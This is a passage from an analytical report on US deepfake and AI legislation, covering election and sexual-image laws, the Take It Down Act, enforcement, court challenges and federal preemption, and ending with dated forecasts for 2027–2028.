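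The first laws applied only to people who acted with a specified purpose. In 2024 California and Hawaii passed laws without that requirement, and judges found both unconstitutional. Minnesota's legislators instead made their law stricter about intent that year, raising the standard of fault on falsity from negligence to recklessness.

Since the rulings, purpose requirements have returned, so far in proposals. Powers Gardner and Cleland want election laws to require both knowing falsity and an intent to deceive voters or keep them from voting. *Prohibiting AI Election Interference* (Balderree, 2026) outlines a Utah state senator's bill to ban some deepfakes for 45 days before a convention, primary or general election. The bill combines all three kinds of definition, since the item must be AI-made, realistic enough to convince a reasonable person, and made without the depicted person's consent.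 It must also be "intended to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election".

That phrase is the draft's weak point, since the court in *Ex parte Stafford* found that similar words exclude almost nothing. The outline also attaches the intent to the deepfake, so a voter who recklessly reposts someone else's clip could be guilty without having that intent herself. New Mexico's 2024 law is better worded. According to Larkin, it applies to a distributor who intends to change how people vote "by misleading" them into believing that the depicted person did or said what the fake shows. Those two words exclude a satirist who hopes to win votes with an obvious joke, and Utah's legislators could add them before the bill is introduced.

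## Whether the laws changed what people did

Nobody appears to have measured whether any single state law changed how many people make or share harmful deepfakes, so the best evidence comes from the Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law on sexual images. Researchers who watched three forums found that sexual deepfakes did not become rarer after Congress passed the act, but their data end before any platform had to comply. For elections, the evidence is mostly counts of AI-made advertisements and a few complaints.

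### The Take It Down Act

The Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent, or to threaten to do so. It covers a genuine photograph or a "digital forgery" made with AI or other software. According to the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, a fake of an adult is covered only if the image is not a matter of public concern and the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor.

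The Act also covers websites and apps that provide a forum for users' posts. After a year to prepare, they have had to remove an intimate image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request since May 19, 2026. A cropped or re-edited version may therefore need a new request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can seek $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). Platforms are immune from liability for removing a reported image in good faith, and free speech groups worry that this will encourage them to delete lawful posts.

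### Three forums after the House vote

The House of Representatives passed the bill on April 28, 2025, after Trump had indicated he would sign it. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down, saying a critical service provider had cut it off. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, treated the two events as one shock. They counted weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025 on the anonymous message board 4chan and on two pornography forums whose names they withheld to avoid sending them visitors.

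To estimate what would have happened without the shock, the researchers built a "synthetic control" for each deepfake section of a forum. This is a weighted mix of the site's other pornography sections, with weights chosen to match the deepfake section's activity before the House vote. The estimated effect is any gap between the deepfake section and its synthetic control after the vote. The researchers then repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, as if it had been the target, to see how often such a sharp break appeared by chance.

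| Section | Average weekly gap after the shock | Rank of the break among all sections tested |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes: posts | 737 more | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, deepfakes: newly active contributors | 111 more | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated": posts | 103 more | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "Fakes": posts | 17 more | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities": posts | 65 fewer | 8th of 48 |
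| 4chan, adult requests: posts | 3,294 more | 1st of 10 |

The only decrease was in celebrity posts on Website B, and it could have been due to chance. Uploaders there choose their own tags, so some may have stopped using the celebrity tag. The increases were large and lasted through the 23 weeks of follow-up. The 737 extra posts a week on Website A equal nearly half the deepfake section's weekly average for the whole period. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts on 4chan's request board, 86% were requests for sexual fakes, often of a girlfriend, wife, co-worker or classmate.

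Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the shock mostly moved activity between sites. They inferred this without following individual users, and their figures suggest that the move explains only part of the rise. MrDeepfakes had collected about 49,000 posts in seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Even if it was much busier towards the end, its users could hardly account for 737 extra posts a week on Website A alone.

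Better and cheaper image generators are a more likely cause of much of the growth. This is a serious problem for the design, because new generators would increase AI fakes but not ordinary pornography, and the method would count the difference as an effect of the law. Other events also make the timing hard to interpret. Activity on Website A began to outpace the comparison group in mid-March, around a British deadline for sites to assess illegal content and six weeks before the House vote. 4chan was offline for eleven days in April and had just come back when the House voted.

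The data end eight months before the removal duty began and before anyone had been convicted, so they show only how people reacted to the news of a law. They also don't cover images that pupils share at school. Still, the removal duty may have little effect on some of these sites. Website A appears to ignore removal requests, and its registration and hosting records point to Belize. 4chan accepts requests, but its threads disappear within days, often before anyone could act on a request.

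### Who has been prosecuted

James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under the Act. Between December 2024 and June 2025 he harassed at least six women with real and fake nude images, and sent one victim's co-workers a fake video of her having sex with her father. Local police charged him with misdemeanours, but he continued after his release, and they referred the case to the FBI. He pleaded guilty on April 7, 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*.

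A judge sentenced him to 15 years that September (Cole, 2026, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). Most of that sentence must rest on his other crimes, cyberstalking and making obscene images of children, because the new offence under the Take It Down Act carries at most three years. The offence also applied only to the last weeks of his campaign. But Ohio has no deepfake law, so the Act gave prosecutors a charge that covered the fakes of adult women.

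In May 2026 federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged two more men, apparently unconnected. Offenhartz (2026), in *They created AI nudes that got millions of views online*, reports that one allegedly published at least 240 albums of fakes of female politicians, musicians and other celebrities. The other's alleged victims included recent high school graduates. Beck, a reporter for the newsletter Court Watch, knew of no other defendants by July. In June the government used the Act to seize two web addresses used to publish hundreds of thousands of fakes of famous women. Italian police had reported the site, and French police arrested a man in Nice. Authorities can therefore reach foreign operators, but this case took the work of three countries.

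The FTC has been slower to use its powers. Before the deadline, it sent reminders to companies including Apple, Meta and X (ABA Journal, *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*, 2026). It then warned 12 nudification sites, but told them that its letter was not a formal finding against them (JURIST, *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites*, 2026). The removal duty suits these sites badly, because an app that returns a fake only to the customer who ordered it may have nothing to take down. In September the agency was still explaining to victims how to report a platform that misses the deadline (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). It does not appear to have sued or fined any platform.

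There seems to be no national count of prosecutions under state deepfake laws, so the evidence comes from individual cases. In November 2026, a man in Kenosha County, Wisconsin, faced 12 felony counts under that state's new law on AI-generated intimate images (Hanson (2026), *Kenosha County man faces 12 felony counts under new Wisconsin AI law*). In September, police in Vero Beach, Florida, arrested a man on eight charges, including stalking, and creating and promoting altered sexual depictions (Dorsainvil (2026), *Vero Beach man arrested for using AI*). A later revision of Florida's 2022 law added the charge of creating such depictions. Two Pennsylvania boys received probation in March for fakes of their classmates.

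Civil suits are also scarce. San Francisco has sued the nudification sites, and three Tennessee teenagers have sued xAI over sexual images they say Grok made from their photographs. The teenagers want to represent thousands of others.

### Why there are so few cases

Investigators usually cannot tell which service produced an image unless they have the suspect's device or browsing history, Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, said in Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026). Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and had used over 100 web-based models. Police examined the phone because his victims had reported his threats. Someone who posts a fake anonymously and never contacts the woman in it leaves police far fewer leads, though some offenders are careless. The FBI linked one of the Brooklyn defendants to his account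 by comparing his profile picture with driving-licence records.

The sites are hard to suppress because each owner buys several web addresses, and competitors replace any site that closes. Police also have to learn what the tools can do. Matthew Faranda-Diedrich, a lawyer who handles these cases, told the same reporters that people remember Photoshop and expect a fake to be obvious. He had seen no such case two years earlier and now had five or six at a time. In most, both victims and offenders were between 14 and 16. The shortage of prosecutions is therefore partly deliberate, because many adults would rather not put a 14-year-old through a criminal court, and California's 2024 offence exempts minors.

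The legal guide *Is Deepfake Pornography Illegal?* adds that many laws still require intent to harm. This is the only one of these obstacles that legislators can remove by redrafting the laws. Overcoming the others requires investigators, equipment and cooperation from abroad, which cost money.

### What the federal law adds to state law

The Act leaves state laws on intimate images in force, as WashU Law notes. It makes publishing sexual deepfakes a federal offence, which covers states with no such offence of their own, including Ohio and New Mexico. The Act's removal duty matters more, because Section 230 makes it hard for states to impose one, while Congress can make exceptions to Section 230.

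States have made little effort to match the Act. Maryland extended its intimate image law to computer-generated pictures from July 1, 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Congress, states crack down on AI sexual deepfakes*, but Trump had signed the federal law only six weeks earlier, so legislators had almost certainly written the change already. Twelve days after the signing, Texas legislators approved SB 441 with a 72-hour deadline, longer than the federal limit of 48 hours. Florida's law and the original version of California's AB 1705 matched the federal limit.

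State legislators have more often regulated what the Act leaves out. Its criminal offence covers only publishing a sexual deepfake or threatening to. Michigan's law, signed three months after the Act, also punishes people who make one without the subject's written consent (404 Media). California's AB 621 covered the companies that supply nudification sites, and Minnesota then banned the services. In August 2025, 47 attorneys general also asked search engines to steer users away from nudification tools and payment companies to stop serving them.

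### Advertisements in the 2026 campaign

Congress has passed no equivalent law on political deepfakes, so candidates in the 2026 midterm elections faced only state laws. By May, the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI, and 48% of them disclosed this (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*). By early September it had found 164, with nearly $80 million spent on them, and only 31% disclosed the use of AI (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). Of the 131 ads the project added over the summer, roughly 35 had a disclosure.

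The true share without a label is probably even higher, because the project found its examples partly by searching for disclaimers. But these figures do not measure how many campaigns broke the law, because they include uses of AI that deceive nobody and many advertisements that ran where no label was required. Louisiana's new law, for example, does not cover candidates for federal office.

A label can also be easy to miss. The National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, released a realistic fake video of the Texas Democrat James Talarico reciting social media posts he had written years before. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that the video was labeled "AI-generated" in small type in the lower right-hand corner. Although Texas has no disclaimer exception, a prosecutor would struggle to prove an intent to deceive when a video is labeled and the words are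 the candidate's own.

Few people complained to the authorities, and the complaints that reporters covered mostly concerned exaggerated attacks. Besides those in Texas and Montana, there were two in Oregon, which passed a labelling law in 2024. The law was not tested until 2026 (VanderHart 2026, *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law*). One complaint came from a Democratic candidate and concerned unlabelled videos by Jonathan Lockwood, who was seeking the Republican nomination for Congress. One video showed the incumbent, Janelle Bynum, with claws, and the governor with glowing red eyes, tormenting children in what looked like a Satanic ritual.

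Lockwood could face a fine of up to $10,000, but the law covers only what a reasonable person would believe is real, and it exempts satire. The second investigation is about a county candidate who may have used AI images of herself. Both investigations were still open in July, after the primary. If the state's first cases involve a cartoonish attack and a candidate's flattering images of herself, they are not yet evidence that the law can stop the kind of fraud legislators had in mind.

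### Do labels change what viewers believe?

Most election deepfake laws rely on labels to undo the deception. The Kansas Press Association describes two experiments from 2025 in which 7,579 Americans saw posts with misleading AI-generated images. Those who saw warning labels were less likely to believe the posts' claims. Labels saying only that AI had made the image had little effect on people's willingness to share or otherwise engage with it. Another study found that people rated headlines as less accurate when a label attributed them to AI, so a label can also make people doubt something true.

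The evidence gives modest support to labelling laws. Warnings reduce belief in a deepfake when people notice them, but a warning in small type may satisfy the law and have little effect. Larger type would probably work better, but the judges in California and Hawaii objected to requiring it. Labels that software can read avoid the problem of size, but they help only if software reads them. California requires digital labels in AI-generated images, yet most chatbots do not look for them (Ahmed 2026, *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*).

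Maryland, one of the few states whose ban applies even to labelled deepfakes, also relies on corrections. Its top election official must publicly correct credibly reported misinformation about voting procedures, results or rights. The official can also ask a court to order the removal of a false claim, but not by an online service that merely hosts it. A public correction restricts nobody's speech, so it is much safer from a First Amendment challenge than the ban, but like other counterspeech, it may come too late.

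## What the record predicts about laws for more capable AI

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, uses the term "pacing problem" for cases where "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation" (*The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, ASU News, 2018). In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), he argued that technology was accelerating while legal oversight was, "if anything, slowing down". He expected some rules to become obsolete and some problems to have no meaningful oversight.

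In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a different problem. People can still redirect a technology while it is new, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow", as quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. A faster legislature would solve Marchant's problem but not Collingridge's, because it would still have to choose between acting on little knowledge and acting late.

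### Testing the two theories on deepfakes

If Marchant is right, deepfake laws should fall out of date and stay that way, some harms should have no law, and revisions should become rarer. The Texas election law fits the first prediction, since it still does not cover cloned voices nearly four years after anyone could make one. Virginia's wording on altered images and Minnesota's definition of an election deepfake do not fit it, because both still cover nearly everything that newer tools produce. The second prediction fits nudification services, which no law targeted for about six years, but by 2026 every state except Ohio had some kind of deepfake law. The third prediction was wrong, because legislators revised their deepfake laws about twice as often after 2022 as before, though still too slowly to keep up with the technology.

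Collingridge's dilemma implies that early laws are likely to target the wrong harm and late laws are likely to meet strong resistance, and both happened with deepfakes. California's legislators wrote their 2019 law on sexual deepfakes with film performers in mind, but much of the harm fell on classmates, co-workers and former partners. By the time Minnesota banned nudification services in 2026, people could download tens of thousands of modified models that no state can recall, and xAI had a popular product to defend in court. The laws were easy to correct, as the smooth passage of AB 621 showed, but the technology was much harder to control.

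### Reasons for hope and for doubt

The main reason for optimism is that states copy one another. The Brennan Center (2024) counted 14 states that enacted rules on political deepfakes in the first seven months of 2024. States also copy more ambitious laws. In July 2026 Illinois enacted an AI safety law modelled on those of California and New York (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). But copying also spreads mistakes, as it did when Montana used Public Citizen's definition.

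Bipartisan votes are a second reason for optimism, and a third is that wording based on results has lasted. But a law on AI agents or on models that can help with cyberattacks would need an equally stable description of the harm, and nobody has yet found one as simple as the deepfake wording, "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it.

Pessimists can point out that legislators passed the strongest laws only after somebody had been hurt, and that Minnesota's ban on nudification services came seven years after the DeepNude app. Judges have since blocked election deepfake laws in three states and put the Minnesota ban on hold.

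How much this matters for more capable AI depends on whether its harms also start small. Deepfake victims could testify, and legislators could then write a better law to protect later victims. If a new system's first serious harm were an attack that shut down a region's hospitals, spending seven years learning from victims would be a very poor way to regulate it.

### Were deepfakes an easy case?

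CAID calls election deepfake bills "low-friction" because both parties can agree that the harm is real without taking a position on regulating AI in general. Sexual deepfake bills are even easier to pass, since legislators can identify a victim, define the act, attach a penalty and refer to existing crimes. Bills that need new regulatory systems tend to stall. The Brennan Center found "remarkably little new policy" on other uses of AI that affect elections, such as attacks on election security, during the months when the 14 states acted on deepfakes.

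If that is right, the speed of deepfake lawmaking is an upper limit on how quickly states will revise laws for more capable AI. Legislators took a median of about five years to revise laws about a harm that anyone could see on a phone. They will probably be slower where the harm is technical, the victims are hard to identify and large companies oppose the bill.

One reply is that deepfake laws are a hard case because they regulate speech. States can regulate brakes or medicines without having to satisfy strict scrutiny, and the same might be true of AI safety. On this view, the losses in California, Hawaii and Montana are weak evidence about other AI laws.

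xAI's challenge to another California law tests that reply. AB 2013, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2024, requires developers of generative AI to post high-level summaries of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect, according to PPC Land. It argued among other things that the law compels it to speak and takes its trade secrets without compensation.

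*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that a court could apply. Strict scrutiny is the default when a state requires someone to say something specific. Intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for a law to pass, applies to commercial speech. The most lenient test, from the Supreme Court case *Zauderer*, covers "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures, and most laws judged under it survive.

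In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI a preliminary injunction. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare AI models. But he chose intermediate scrutiny over the lenient test, since the Supreme Court has used the lenient one only for misleading advertising, and he warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint that the company relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. On November 18 xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse him, and the court had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

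So the reply is only partly right. Free speech claims reach well beyond deepfakes, but they do not always weaken a law to the same degree. A judge blocked most of California's 2024 election law within weeks, while the training-data law has been in force for eleven months.

AI safety laws may be more vulnerable to First Amendment challenges than laws about training data. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made online services report on risks to children, because it required businesses to give opinions about harm. In November 2026 the court let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations, but paused a requirement to report climate-related financial risk (Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*). A summary of training data resembles the emissions report, while a published assessment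 of whether a model could cause a catastrophe looks more like the financial risk report. California could answer that its AI safety law asks companies to publish their own policies in their own words, which the Ninth Circuit has suggested a state may require.

States passed deepfake laws easily but had trouble defending the election-related ones in court. Laws on AI developers are likely to be harder to pass, but easier to defend as long as they require developers to disclose facts.

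### Colorado's two years of rewriting

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, enacted in May 2024, was the first comprehensive state AI law. It covered "high-risk" systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, insurance or medical care. Companies that built or used them had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run risk management programmes and assess each system's impact every year. Governor Jared Polis asked for changes when he signed it.

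Colorado legislators could not agree on a rewrite in an August 2025 special session and delayed the law's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). xAI sued on April 9, 2026. The Justice Department moved to join the case, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences between groups while exempting discrimination meant to promote diversity. The state's attorney general then agreed to hold off enforcement.

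A replacement bill appeared on May 1. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026), and Polis signed it on May 14. The new law, SB 26-189, drops the risk programmes and impact assessments. Companies must instead tell people when an automated tool will materially influence such a decision, explain an unfavourable result within 30 days, and offer a human review where that is commercially reasonable. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says the law "dramatically narrows" companies' new duties. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes a shift in focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes, much like that in the better deepfake definitions.

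Colorado changed its law twice in two years, faster than almost any state changed a deepfake law. This is weak evidence against the claim that deepfakes set the upper limit on the speed of revision, because the 2024 act never applied to anybody and legislators learned nothing from enforcing it. The pressure came from companies, the governor and a lawsuit. California's AB 621, by contrast, strengthened the state's law in response to gaps found in enforcement. Counting revisions gives both states' changes equal weight, although only California's responded to the technology's effects on people.

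### California, New York and laws on frontier models

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write and follow safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and face lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost. Twelve days earlier, he had signed three bills on election deepfakes. These decisions by the same governor in the same month are strong evidence for the easy-case argument.

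Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which makes developers of the largest models publish their safety frameworks, disclose how they assess risk and report serious incidents. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. AI Law Tracker lists the RAISE Act's start date as January 1, 2027.

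| Law | Enacted | Changes | Time from enactment to first duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act | May 2024 | Postponed after 15 months, replaced after 24 | Never applied; the replacement is due 31 months after the original |
| California AB 2013, training data | September 2024 | None by a court so far | 15 months |
| California SB 53, frontier models | September 2025 | Narrower successor to a vetoed bill | 3 months |
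| New York RAISE Act, frontier models | December 2025 | Rewriting agreed at signing | 12 months |
| Minnesota nudification ban | May 2026 | On hold during xAI's appeal | Under 3 months |

States quickly replaced vetoed bills on more capable AI and rewrote signed ones, but most of the changes lightened the duties. When legislators revised their deepfake laws, by contrast, they widened most of them. This is probably because nobody lobbied for the people who make fake nudes, whereas the companies that build large models had lawyers, trade associations and, from December 2025, the federal government on their side.

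### Federal attempts to displace state laws

In December 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which set up a process for challenging state AI laws and called for a federal law to override them, with an exemption for child safety. According to Proskauer (2026), the Colorado case appears to be the first in which the federal government tried to invalidate a state AI law under that policy. Federal officials can also fall behind changes in state law. A July 2026 federal proposal singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which the state had repealed two months earlier (Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

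Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the view of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, that no president or agency can erase state AI laws. This is right about a president acting alone but too broad about agencies, which can displace state law if Congress has given them the power. The main threat to state laws is an act of Congress.

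Two federal proposals to block state AI laws were under consideration in June 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The override would apply to laws about AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The White House offered to accept a federal child safety law, age checks and the NO FAKES Act in exchange for blocking state AI laws (Stan, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, 2026).

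The NO FAKES Act would give everyone a federal property right in their voice and likeness. Platforms that made no good-faith effort to remove unauthorised deepfakes would face penalties of up to $750,000 per work. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on June 18, although senators of both parties worried about its effect on speech. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) quotes NetChoice's objection that the bill "fails to deliver the uniform national standard its sponsors promised".

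Most deepfake laws would be safe under the House draft because they punish people who make or share images, while the draft concerns AI development. The draft would most clearly apply to SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Its effect on laws that regulate tools is less clear. An exemption for child safety would protect Tennessee's ban on tools designed to make child abuse imagery, but it might not protect Minnesota's nudification ban, which also covers adults.

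States are acting without waiting for Congress. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June, six months after Trump's warning, that states were regulating AI more. In September Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on children's online safety, which require AI companies, among other things, to have safeguards against teenage suicide and self-harm (Law360's *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids*). An exemption for child safety gives legislators a good reason to write AI rules as child safety rules, including rules that might otherwise have applied to everyone.

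Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the new majority to want strict regulation but notes that any bill must survive a presidential veto. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks a federal standard is possible but expects the patchwork of state laws to continue.

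### Which drafting remedies would help

Collingridge's advice, as Genus and Stirling summarise it, included choosing options whose mistakes are easy to correct and not depending on a single option. Three drafting techniques could bring similar flexibility to legislation.

A sunset clause requires legislators to vote again to keep a law, but it doesn't ensure that they reconsider its content. California extended its 2019 election law without improving it, and Massachusetts let its law lapse before it had been tested in a campaign. Sunset clauses also work poorly for laws that require companies to build something, because companies have less reason to invest in compliance if the requirement may expire. Requiring a public report a year before the expiry date would at least give legislators evidence to vote on.

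Delegated rulemaking lets an agency fill in a law's details. In Colorado the attorney general must write rules on what companies tell people after an unfavourable decision, and may define "materially influence". His department took comments in September 2026, published a revised draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects to much of the draft but concedes that it includes constructive changes in response to the September comments. No legislature in the deepfake record corrected a text within weeks of hearing complaints about it.

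The timetable is the law's weak point. The rules are due on January 1, 2027, the day the law takes effect, so companies will have almost no time to read them. The attorney general has promised in a cover letter to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and the Chamber wants a binding delay of at least twelve months. That request is partly self-interested, but it has some merit because the promise does not bind the next attorney general.

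Rulemaking would work less well for deepfakes. Montana's political practices commissioner took four months to decide that three mailers were satire, and judges are suspicious of officials with discretion over political speech. An agency could safely decide technical matters such as the format of a label, but legislators should still define crimes.

The third technique is to describe the conduct and leave out the technology. Powers Gardner and Cleland propose that conduct lawful without AI should generally stay lawful with it. Their own example shows that older laws can cover the use of AI well enough and still fail on the facts of a case. Prosecutors charged the consultant behind the New Hampshire robocalls, which used a cloned voice, under ordinary laws on voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him in June 2025 after his lawyers argued that the national party had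 not sanctioned the primary and that Biden was not a declared candidate on the ballot.

The principle fits election fraud better than it fits sexual images. Few people could paint a convincing nude of a classmate, so legislators had little reason to forbid such images until software let anyone make one in minutes.

Laws on frontier models have to name the technology they regulate. SB 53 identifies these models by the amount of computation used to train them, a measure that will miss dangerous systems if developers learn to build them with less. To address this, the law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. For a law that must name a technology, a scheduled review looks like the best available remedy, though legislators still have to act on the recommendations.

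### Predictions for 2027 and 2028

The percentages below are rough judgements. Where the record offers a rate, the prediction starts from it.

1. By the end of 2028, legislators will have revised between four and ten of the states' election deepfake laws (75%). About 31 laws over two years, at the past rate of one revision every sixteen years per law, would give four. The rate should rise because all fifty legislatures meet in 2027, with three court defeats to consider and a presidential election ahead.

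2. At least ten states will have revised their laws on sexual deepfakes by the same date (85%). The rate in the sixteen well-documented laws was one revision every seven years, which implies about 14 among 48 states. That sample leans towards states that revise, so ten is a safer number.

3. No more than one of California, Hawaii and Montana will enact a narrower election law to replace the one a judge blocked by the end of 2027 (70%). Texas left an unconstitutional provision in its code after *Stafford*, California appealed, and Hawaii's legislators finished their 2026 session without a repair.

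4. Texas's election law will still cover only video at the March 2028 primary (60%). Legislators have one regular session before then, and each chamber has already let the other's bill die.

5. At least three more states will ban services that make nude images of real people by the end of 2028, and most of those laws will allow images made with consent (75%). Minnesota's votes were nearly unanimous, states copy one another, and xAI's lawsuit has shown drafters where the Minnesota text is weakest. A broad ruling against Minnesota in the Eighth Circuit would make this much less likely.

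6. Colorado's attorney general will not sue anyone under the new AI law before July 2027 (90%). The court order in xAI's case bars enforcement until 14 days after a ruling on the company's request for an injunction, and the law generally gives companies 60 days to correct a violation.

7. The Ninth Circuit will leave California's training-data law in force when it decides xAI's current appeal (75%). The company has to show that it is likely to win, and the climate ruling suggests that the court will accept factual disclosures.

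8. By the end of 2028 somebody will have challenged the safety disclosures required by California, New York or Illinois on free speech grounds (65%). xAI sued three states over AI laws in the seven months to July 2026, and Ninth Circuit decisions on risk reports give a challenger something to cite.

9. Congress will not enact a general override of state AI laws before the end of 2027 (85%), because a Democratic Congress and a Republican president would have to agree on what replaces them. Any override that passes in 2028 will exempt state laws on child abuse imagery (95%).

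10. No state will have a law in force by the end of 2028 that lets officials stop the release of an AI model because it is too dangerous (80%). Newsom vetoed the bill that came closest, its successors rely on disclosure, and Colorado gave up its duty of care before the duty began. A disaster that voters could trace to a particular model would change the odds quickly, as the Grok images did for Minnesota's ban.
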